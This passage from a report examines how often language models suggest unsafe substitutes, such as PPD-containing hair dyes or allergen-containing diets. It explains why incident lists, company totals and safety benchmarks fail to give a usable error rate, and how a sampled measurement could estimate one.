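Of the 1,867 products whose ingredients the dermatologists could check, 85 (about 4.6%) were unsuitable. The rate varied widely between allergens. GPT-4 made no such mistakes for formaldehyde, but nine of the 15 hair dyes it suggested to people allergic to para-phenylenediamine (PPD) contained PPD. This chemical produces the colour in many permanent dyes, so a product that does the same job is likely to contain it. Substitutes are probably riskiest when the harmful ingredient is also the one that makes the product work.

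The study has limits as a measure of substitution advice. GPT-4 answered the questions between September 2023 and January 2024 without web access, and only one dermatologist checked each product. The study also didn't test whether the suggested products worked well.

An earlier study, *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT* (Niszczota and Rybicka, 2023), examined 56 diets that ChatGPT wrote for imaginary people with food allergies and found a similar problem. Four of the diets (7%) contained the allergen, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research*. With so few diets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* notes that one error was almond milk in a nut-free diet. Almond milk is a common replacement for people with a different dietary restriction, avoiding cow's milk.

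*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* found that 30 of 276 answers (11%) to questions about diabetes medication during the fast conflicted with the guideline or were unsafe. *Med-Diet* gives no rate, but its examples include GPT-4o suggesting kelp soup, which is high in iodine, to patients with an overactive thyroid. These are errors in health advice generally, and only some would involve substitutions.

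Lists of incidents can't fill the gap. The rate we want is

unsafe substitutes recommended / requests for a substitute

A list of incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it includes an unknown share of the failures and doesn't count how often models gave advice. It favours advice that is funny or shocking enough to share, and some of the evidence is false, since Google reported a large number of faked screenshots of AI Overviews. Bad advice that causes no obvious harm rarely appears. If a chatbot recommends fresh lemon juice for canning, the cook will have nothing to report if the jars turn out fine, as most of them probably will.

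Large totals from companies don't help much either. Pak'nSave's owner told Newshub that the recipe bot had produced 35,000 meal ideas, but nobody published how many were dangerous, and some users were trying to provoke bad ones. Google found content violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure covers obscene as well as harmful content, depends on what Google's checks caught, and includes every kind of query. If one query in 1,000 asked for a substitute and all the violations were among those, the rate for substitutes could be as high as one in 7,000. Google described the queries behind its odd answers as generally uncommon, but Platformer objected that asking how to make cheese stick to pizza is an ordinary use of a search engine.

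General safety scores have the opposite problem. They have a known number of questions, but researchers choose those questions because they are dangerous. To get from such a score to a rate in everyday use, we would also need to know how often real requests contain a hazard:

rate of unsafe advice = share of requests with a hazard × share of those hazards missed

A model that missed 40% of hazards would miss one in 4% of all requests if one request in ten was hazardous, and in 0.04% if one in 1,000 was. Its miss rate for hazards involving substitutes may also differ from its average. If questions about substitutes made up 5% of a test, a model could get all of them wrong and still score 95%.

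A direct measurement would start with a random sample of real requests for substitutes. Specialists would judge whether each suggestion works, whether it is safe for the likely use, and how serious the harm could be. The sample would have to be large, because the worst errors are probably rare. If none of *n* answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous would therefore take about 30,000 checked answers with no dangerous ones.
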